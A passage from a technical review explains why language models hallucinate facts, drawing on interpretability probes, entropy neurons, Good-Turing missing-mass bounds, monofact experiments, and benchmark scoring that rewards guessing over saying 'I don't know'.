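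Ferrando and colleagues tested what the features do by adding their directions to the hidden state at the last token of a name. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads, which are components of the attention operation, retrieve facts from the name. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was well known, while adding the known-name direction increased it. They also tried random directions of the same size for comparison.

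This suggests a way for one feature to affect many predictions. If the model attends less to an unfamiliar name, less information about that person's supposed birthday, birthplace and employer may reach the output. The experiment measured attention but didn't test whether the model's distribution over dates became flatter. The same directions change how often the chat version refuses to answer, which shows that post-training can use features from pretraining.

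### Traces of training frequency

A related signal may come from how often the training data mentioned a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and companies' chief executives. They used three models with public training data: OLMo with 1 billion parameters, OLMo with 7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion.

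When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a hidden state for Miles Davis into one that produces "trumpet". For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula approximates this computation for nearly every subject:

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state for the subject and $o$ is the final hidden state that yields the answer. The researchers measured how well the formula worked by using it to edit $s$, for instance so that the model would predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. Success at these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with the frequency of the answer.

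A good linear formula consistently appeared once pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues also used the formula's quality to estimate roughly how often a term had appeared in the training data. These estimates were much better than those based on the model's log probabilities and accuracy alone, and the method also worked on a model with different training data.

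The hidden states therefore contain some information about how often a fact appeared in training that the output probabilities don't fully reflect. But nothing in this experiment suggests that the model uses this information to estimate whether it has learned a fact. The edits test how the model retrieves a fact, while the link between retrieval and frequency in training is only a correlation. The thresholds are averages across facts of the same kind, and are far above the one or two mentions that matter for an obscure birthday.

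### Neurons that make predictions flatter

A model with an internal signal that it doesn't know a fact still needs a way to lower its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two groups of neurons in the last layer that can do this. One group, called entropy neurons, has large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers.

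These neurons work through a normalisation step that rescales the final hidden state to a standard size before the model compares it with the stored token vectors. An entropy neuron adds a vector $n$ that is nearly invisible in this comparison. The hidden state $h$ becomes longer, the normalisation shrinks it again, and every token's score $z_i$ shrinks by the same factor:

$$z_i' \approx \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + n \rVert}\, z_i.$$

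If $n$ is three quarters as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, the scores fall to 80 percent of their previous size. If the model's top two candidates were 2 points apart and the others had negligible probability, the top candidate's probability would drop from 88 to 83 percent, but it would still rank first.

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much individual neurons in GPT-2 Small affect the loss by fixing each one at its average activity. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. When they also held the normalisation constant, the entropy neurons lost much of their effect on the loss, while the random neurons' effect stayed about the same. They found entropy neurons in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA 2 7B.

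The other group moves predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. When the Pythia model with 410 million parameters was less certain, its predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies, which are a sensible default for a model that can't tell what comes next. Holding the activity of some neurons in its last layer constant changed how close its predictions were to these frequencies.

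One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small shows why log loss would encourage such a mechanism. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers then gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Models usually become very confident during the copy. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

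This is good causal evidence that pretraining produces components that regulate confidence. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably not keep these neurons unless they lowered the loss. But the experiments used general and repeated text instead of facts, so they don't show what activates the neurons when an unfamiliar name appears. An entropy neuron also flattens the whole next-token distribution at a given position. It can't lower a model's confidence in a date without also weakening its preference between two date formats, unless those choices happen at different tokens.

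### Confidence from the same parts that produce the answer

A probe for uncertainty might detect either an estimate made in a separate part of the network or how well the model's ordinary recall process is working. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in eight models, three of them base models. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were correct.

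They then blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name of a politician, and restored the hidden state at one location at a time. If the same parts of the model are responsible for both the correct answer and the probe's confidence, restoring a location that brings back half of the answer's lost probability should also bring back about half of the lost confidence. On 100 factual questions, this rule explained more than 60 percent of the variation in most cases. They also switched off whole layers. The effects on accuracy and on the probe matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although the match was typically looser than in the restoration experiment.

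One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the hidden state for "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence. In another case, the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, and the probe's confidence may have followed the process that produced that answer.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly uses the same mechanisms that answer the question. This fits the idea that a model's uncertainty can be the absence of a strong stored answer, without a separate representation of "I don't know". But their probe used the last layer, so some of the match may arise because the probe measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is. Features that mark a name as unfamiliar, like those in Gemma 2, could also be an early part of the same process.

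### Probes that detect topic or difficulty

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about the model's knowledge of a particular fact. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions about capitals right and 10 percent of questions about birthdays. On an equal mix of the two, a probe that detects only the type of question can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether the model will be right. But within either type, it can't distinguish a fact the model knows from one it doesn't.

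The poor transfer that Cohen and colleagues found is consistent with this problem, since signs of difficulty differ between datasets. Ferrando and colleagues avoid the simplest version of the problem by requiring their features to work separately for players, films, songs and cities. Within each type, however, familiar names are also more famous. Researchers could check for this by comparing equally obscure people, or by training a second probe on another model's hidden states. If it predicted the first model's errors as well as the first probe did, the signal would mostly reflect how hard the questions are for models in general.

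*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a follow-up, uses a different control. It samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that are correct as a measure of the model's knowledge. It controls for this share when testing whether an internal signal helps predict what the model does after its first answer, such as whether it changes that answer. The probe also has to improve on a baseline that includes the first answer's correctness, its average log probability and the model's stated confidence. This control can separate a signal about one particular answer from general knowledge of the question, but it can't show whether a P(IK) probe detects knowledge or obscurity, because the share of correct answers is what such a probe is meant to predict.

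### Errors made with high certainty

Models make some errors without any sign of doubt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives a false answer with high certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a model as having that knowledge if it gave the right answer consistently over repeated attempts.

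The researchers then asked the same questions in different contexts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. Another, written with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students preparing for a test that one of them only needs to pass. When the model gave a wrong answer in these contexts, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and the semantic entropy of repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors.

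Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were above this threshold. In the child setting, the base Mistral model gave the first token of its answer a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20 percent of its errors. Certainty in errors was about as high for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as for the 9-billion-parameter one, and sometimes slightly higher. The same questions tended to produce confident errors in both settings. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27 percent by the probability measure, compared with 4 percent for randomly chosen sets of errors.

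These numbers are compatible with good calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 800 answers with 90 percent confidence and 200 with 30 percent confidence. It makes 80 errors in the first group and 140 in the second, so 36 percent of its errors come with high confidence. Still, the finding shows that a system relying only on output certainty will miss many errors, including some the model could have avoided.

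In the Alice and Bob setting, if Bob is a mediocre student, a wrong answer may be a reasonable continuation of the text even when the base model has stored the right one. That could explain why the model gives wrong answers, but not why it gives a particular one with such high confidence, since a struggling student could make many different mistakes. The child setting also produced confident errors, and it doesn't describe a weak student in this way.

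Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the models' outputs, so a probe of the hidden states might still have detected these errors. They also left out cases where a model has learned something false and is certain of it. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls high-certainty errors delusions and reports that they are harder to remove than ordinary hallucinations and persist even when the model is given evidence against them. Log loss gives no reason to expect an internal sign of uncertainty about a falsehood that the training text repeats consistently.

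### When probes and answers disagree

When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model may appear to represent the truth but output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared each model's choice between two answers with the output of a linear probe, trained separately on the final hidden state to judge whether an answer was correct.

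The probes were always more accurate, but by very different amounts. For GPT-J, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 62.5 percent on yes/no questions based on web searches, from 84.1 to 88.6 percent on science questions, and from 50.4 to 71.0 percent on a set of true and false statements. The probes were also much better calibrated on two of the three datasets.

Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answer occurred when at least one of them was uncertain. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure. In other cases, each method did better on a different set of questions, and averaging their predictions beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model was confidently wrong were common only for the true and false statements. The models' direct answers on those statements were close to guessing, and Liu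 and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result considerably.

The probes also had an advantage because they learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true and false statements, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on the web questions. These two models could therefore use much of their seemingly hidden knowledge in their answers once they were trained on the task.

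## Why rare facts must be guessed

A base model can have internal signs that it lacks a fact and still make a false claim about it. The main explanation is statistical, and it would apply even to a model with unlimited memory and error-free training data. People write about many facts that are missing from the training data. A model that imitates their writing well will make claims of this kind about as often as people do, but it has no way to get most of them right.

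### Estimating what the training data left out

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about three people who appear once each. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, which here is 3 out of 10.

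To see why this works, take one of the ten statements out at random and treat it as the new arrival. It concerns somebody missing from the other nine only if it is one of the three singletons, and the chance of that is 30 percent. More generally, let $q_i$ be the share of all statements from this source that are about person $i$. The expected share of singletons among $n$ statements, and the expected chance that the next statement is about a new person, are

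$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n}.$$

These two sums differ by at most $1/n$.

In statistics, the missing mass is the chance that the next statement has a new subject. Ten statements give only a rough estimate of it. With a million statements, the estimate has a 99 percent probability of being within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, whatever the distribution of subjects, according to a result that Kalai and colleagues quote.

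A model could memorise all three singletons, so they aren't the facts it must get wrong. Their number only indicates how much of the source is about people missing from the training set.

### A lower bound on invention

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turned this estimate into a lower bound on how often a pretrained model invents facts. Its example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant. People often write such posts, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability. When the model generates such posts itself, most of them are false.

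The assumptions are favourable to the model. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each contains at most one statement of fact, and all these statements are true. The facts are also arbitrary. Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true or common, so all of them have the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency. The model writes without a prompt. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

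$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $g$ is the model's distribution over statements and $p$ is the source's. $F$ is the set of true statements and $H$ is the set of false ones, so $g(H)$ is the hallucination rate. $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, the number of facts that occur exactly once in the $n$ training documents, divided by $n$.

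$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures miscalibration. To compute it, we group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, replace $p$ within each group by its average, and take the largest difference between the probabilities that $g$ and the averaged $p$ give to any set of statements. It is zero if the statements that the model generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated on single tokens but mostly produce gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala measure calibration on statements instead.

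In the proof, the source puts about $\widehat{MF}$ of its probability on true statements that are absent from the training data. A calibrated model must put nearly the same total on unseen statements. Averaging within groups could shift some of this probability to statements in the training data, but only a little, because unseen statements are far more numerous. Only a tiny fraction of the unseen statements are true, and the model can't tell which, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunches report a fact that occurs only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be made up.

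In general, the lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorises every training statement. It generates a random unseen statement with probability $\widehat{MF}$ and otherwise repeats a random memorised one. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $\widehat{MF}$.

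Collecting more text may not lower the monofact rate. In data that follow a power law, the share of items that occur exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

### Invented references and arithmetic errors

The bound is high only for kinds of fact that tend to occur once. Except for very recent publications, a scholarly reference should appear many times in a large collection, because authors list their papers on their CVs, universities list them on web pages, and several competing indexes try to cover them all. The missing mass for references should therefore be low.

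Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and in 2023 lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and Vempala say their theory doesn't account for invented references. They suspect the cause is limited capacity, because a model's parameters have to store much more than titles. If so, a model could avoid these errors by consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from its own training data.

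The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, because it assumes that the training data give no clue about unseen facts. Perhaps nobody has ever written that 17 is less than 252,395, but a model that has learned how numbers work can state it correctly. Models do make arithmetic errors, but these are not an unavoidable result of missing data.

### Generating text and judging text

Kalai and colleagues generalised the result in their 2025 paper, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, which looks easier.

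Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. The training distribution $p$ gives probability only to valid texts. The model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate is $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$, the share of its output that contains an error.

The judging task presents a training text half the time and a random member of $\mathcal{E}$ the other half. To use the language model as a judge, one calls a text valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and invalid otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of texts that this "is it valid?" classifier gets wrong. Then

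$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$ is the gap from the rescaling argument, where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an erroneous text. Each erroneous text appears in the judging task with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so accepting one adds that amount to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The classifier accepts a text only if the model generates it with a probability above the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each of these mistakes adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

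Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts, and let $b$ be the share of training text below the threshold. These rejections add $b/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, at least $b - \delta$ of the model's output is also below the threshold. Valid texts make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, because there are $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors. Adding the contributions from both sides of the threshold gives the bound.

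A single unknown birthday illustrates the bound. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives the right date and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything. It is wrong whenever the text is valid, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. Nothing is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

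The proof doesn't assume a transformer or a model that predicts one token at a time. With many questions instead of one, the threshold becomes $1/m$, where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The correction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ becomes $k/m$, where $k$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question.

### The bound for birthdays

To recover the result for arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Writers either give that answer or say that they don't know. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99 percent, every learning algorithm then produces a model with

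$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If the training data don't contain the answer to a question, that answer can't have influenced the model. The main step in the proof is therefore to treat the correct answer as if it were chosen at random after training. However the classifier labels the 365 dates, it will then be wrong half the time on average when distinguishing the right date from the wrong ones. So its overall error rate is at least about half the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

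There is a nearly matching upper bound. If no question has more than $M$ wrong answers, some efficient algorithm produces a model with $\delta = 0$ and, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\mathrm{err} \le \mathrm{sr}\left(1 - \frac{1}{M+1}\right) + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}.$$

Suppose that a fifth of birthday statements are singletons, so $\mathrm{sr} = 0.20$, and that every question has 364 wrong answers. The table shows what the bounds imply for training sets of different sizes.

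| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound, before subtracting $\delta$ | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With 100 million examples, a model with $\delta = 0$ must get at least 18.0 percent of its answers wrong, and the best such model gets no more than about 20.1 percent wrong. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7 percent. Below about 330,000, it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. These bounds are low because the proof allows generously for sampling error. They don't mean that smaller training sets produce more accurate models.

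The error rate is an average over all birthday questions, including those about Einstein, weighted by how often each question comes up. A model with a 20 percent error rate can therefore always be right about people in the training data and almost always be wrong about everyone else.

### What an invented birthday looks like from inside

The algorithm behind the upper bound produces this pattern. It memorises every answer in the training data, and when it has no memorised answer, it spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers. If writers always give a date, the model assigns probability 1 to a memorised birthday and 1/365 to each date for an unfamiliar person.

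Every invented birthday is then a draw from a uniform distribution over 365 days. The entropy of the model's probabilities is zero for memorised birthdays and 5.90 nats for invented ones, and two samples about the same unfamiliar person would disagree 364 times out of 365. The probabilities therefore distinguish guessed birthdays from memorised ones, even though they don't identify the right date. Kalai and Vempala note that evidence of models "knowing" when they hallucinate agrees with their theory, since even an ideal text predictor should hallucinate.

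A small $\delta$ doesn't guarantee this pattern. Suppose that 80 percent of questions are about people in the training data. For these people, a model gives the right date a probability of 87.5 percent. For everyone else, it puts half its probability on one arbitrary date. It spreads the rest thinly over the other dates in both cases. The share of its output above the threshold is $0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.80$, and almost exactly 80 percent of real text is also above it. So $\delta$ is close to zero, even though the model is far too confident about people outside the training data.

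Log loss penalises this model in a way that $\delta$ doesn't. But the model has to distinguish unfamiliar people from known ones to flatten its predictions for the first group and keep them sharp for the second, so the flat distribution depends on refinement as well as calibration.

Birthdays are also an unusually easy case because every date is about equally common. Many people live in large cities, so a good predictor might give an unfamiliar person a 10 percent chance of having been born in one of them. An invented birthplace would then look less doubtful than an invented birthday. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the correction $2/m$ equals 2 and the theorem gives no bound.

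Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and no abstention. It says that

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest judging error that any model of the given type can achieve. A trigram model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence about a man with either "her mind" or "his mind". It sees only the last two words, which are the same in both sentences, so it gets at least half of the endings wrong. The necessary information is in the prompt, but this type of model can't use it.

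The theory gives no reason to expect flat probabilities when the model itself is the source of the error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Models can also repeat errors from their training text or fail on questions unlike anything in it. In all these cases, they may give a wrong answer high probability, as they did in many of the errors Simhi and colleagues found.

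### Why a model that abstains counts as miscalibrated

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that never errs must have a large $\delta$, which they call a measure of miscalibration. This measure compares the text a model generates with the text in its training data, so a model can become miscalibrated in this sense by answering "I don't know". A weather forecaster's calibration is different because it compares the forecaster's confidence with the truth.

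The next table applies both standards to a single birthday that the training data lack. It again assumes that writers always give the date.

| Response about the unknown birthday | Error rate | $\delta$ | Does the confidence match the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date drawn evenly from all 365 | 99.7% | 0 | Yes, each date has a 1/365 chance |
| The same wrong date every time | 100% | 1 | No |
| "I don't know" every time | 0% | 1 | It claims no date |

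A model that always abstains and one that always bluffs have the same $\delta$, because neither matches what the writers of the training text would have written. Those writers knew the date, so a good imitator writes one. $\delta$ therefore can't be used to tell whether a departure from their text is honest.

If a fifth of questions are about people missing from the training data, a model could abstain on those and answer the rest correctly. All its output would then be above the threshold, compared with 80 percent of real text, so $\delta$ would be 0.20. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of 0.20 leaves a lower bound of about zero on the error rate, which is consistent with the model making no errors. The model could even keep a base model's probabilities and print "I don't know" whenever no date reaches 50 percent, which would leave its internal confidence as accurate as before.

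Examples of abstention in the training text don't solve the problem. If 10 percent of writers say that they don't know a certain person's birthday, the calibrated algorithm also abstains 10 percent of the time. That rate may have little to do with whether the training text included the date. If it didn't, the algorithm makes up a date the other 90 percent of the time.

These results don't mean that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Whether developers train assistants to say "I don't know" depends partly on how tests score that answer.

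### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination changes with the monofact rate. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. The training data were 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing how unevenly the records repeated. As the rate rose, the share of false records in the models' output rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

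Hallucination rose with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't check the exact bound. Miscalibration rose too, so the bound allows a hallucination rate well below the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns tried to treat the bound as an equation and found that the coefficients changed with the model and the data, so they use it only as a guide. Bigram models can also err for a separate reason, by joining one film's director to another film's year. A training set with more singletons contains more distinct films to mix up, which may explain part of the rise in hallucination.

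They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on synthetic biographies with monofact rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To test whether miscalibration could also reduce hallucinations, they repeated 5 percent of the examples in a dataset with a monofact rate of 27.65 percent ten times during the last third of training. In T5-Small, this cut hallucination in freely generated text by about 40 percent. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

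In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent but had almost no effect in the T5 models. These differences are consistent with the bound. When singletons are common, a model must be badly miscalibrated to have a low hallucination rate, but miscalibration can also make a model worse, as with the model that always gives the same wrong date.

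Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model generates uncertain ones less often. This would reduce false statements without making the model better at recognising which facts it lacks. They also warn that the model might generate the repeated facts too often.

### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration lets a model avoid hallucinating only if the model also stops producing new statements. They define innovation as the total probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. When the missing mass is substantial, a calibrated model must innovate. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

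The reason is easy to see from the assumptions. If there are at most $K$ true statements in total and $|U|$ unseen ones, each unseen statement has a chance of at most $K/|U|$ of being true. A model with innovation $I$ therefore has an expected hallucination rate of at least

$$I\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

With a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, at least 99.9 percent of the new statements are false on average. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds rests on the same two assumptions, but it weakens as the training set grows. In this example, it would guarantee nothing once the training set exceeded about a thousand documents. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on training set size and conclude that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still produces new statements.

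In this framework, a fact is anything the source could produce, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. The equal-chances assumption also rules out informed guesses. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption leaves almost no probability for correct statements the model hasn't seen, although scientists regularly find some conjectures more plausible than others.

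They add a set of candidate statements, each with a chance of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected number of discoveries per hallucination among these candidates is then between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance, a model makes one discovery per false claim on average. In their experiments on materials science and gene regulation, training sets with more singletons led to more correct new proposals. For statements like these, a model needs to estimate how plausible each unseen statement is, in addition to distinguishing seen statements from unseen ones.

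### Confidence about unseen people

The ideal algorithm spreads its probability evenly for anyone it hasn't read about, but a trained network may not. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tested this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using small transformers that by default had 44 million parameters outside the token embeddings. They trained the models on synthetic biographies that gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. They tested each person's facts with sentence patterns left out of that person's training biographies, so that a model couldn't succeed by reciting sentences.

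The networks learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned how common each date, city or employer was overall. Their loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. During this plateau, they developed the attention patterns needed to look up a fact from a name. Finally, they learned the individual facts. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

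During the plateau, the networks gave everybody roughly the same distribution, like the forecaster who announces 50 percent every day, so their predictions for people who weren't in the training data were about right. But as soon as the networks began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make confident false predictions about those unseen people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such hallucinations may accompany accurate recall in current models.

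This is evidence that a network that learns facts will not automatically give flat predictions for the facts it lacks. However, the networks were less confident overall about unseen people than about those in their training data, so their probabilities could still help separate the two groups, despite being badly calibrated for unseen people.

The experiment's design may explain much of the overconfidence. The training biographies came from a fixed population, and the networks were trained on the same people repeatedly, in different wordings. After the early steps, hardly any new people appeared, so overconfident predictions about new people could rarely raise the loss. The missing mass was close to zero, so the theory did not predict good calibration for people outside this population. Web text keeps introducing new names, and overconfident guesses about them raise the loss. A useful follow-up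 would add a steady supply of people who appear only once and measure whether the predictions for unseen people become flatter.

The overconfidence also made later learning harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the networks had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped the networks recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention showed the same behaviour, so the researchers attribute most of the damage to the feed-forward layers, where the networks store associations between names and facts.

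## How post-training rewards guessing

A base model that imitates informed writers has to invent facts it lacks. Developers could post-train an assistant to say "I don't know" instead, but current assistants only sometimes do. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three answered incorrectly. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

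Post-training can encourage guessing in at least three ways. Developers compare models on tests that give no credit for declining to answer. Example answers can teach a model to state facts it never learned. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the answers that earned a reward.

### Why a test-taker should always guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. On a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 3 right and 997 wrong, and ranks above a model that always says it doesn't know.

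Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker has. Some response must be correct, and the number of possible responses is finite, so at least one has a positive probability of earning the point. Abstaining never earns it. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web when the search doesn't settle the question.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention scores 0, a guess is worth

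$$q - (1-q)L,$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, the examiner therefore sets the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The table shows what this means for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
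| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67 percent confidence.

An examiner can create the same incentives by giving $t$ points for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. If $t$ is 0.75, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75 percent sure. Several university entrance exams in India deduct points for errors, as the American SAT once did, and state this in their instructions.

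### Telling the model how errors count

Researchers have long penalized errors when evaluating models, but they usually apply the penalty afterward without telling the model, so it has to guess how cautious to be. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong elevator capacity can do far more harm than a made-up acronym. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

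Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that correct answers earn 1 point, errors lose 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. The optimal policy at every penalty is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by that penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often may score higher than a more cautious one when the penalty is small but lower when it is large.

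The 2025 preprint calls following this policy behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by varying the threshold and counting correct answers, errors and abstentions, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a weakness, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could follow every stated threshold on a test and still present guesses as facts in ordinary conversation, where it has to judge how much an error would matter.

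### How ten benchmarks score "I don't know"

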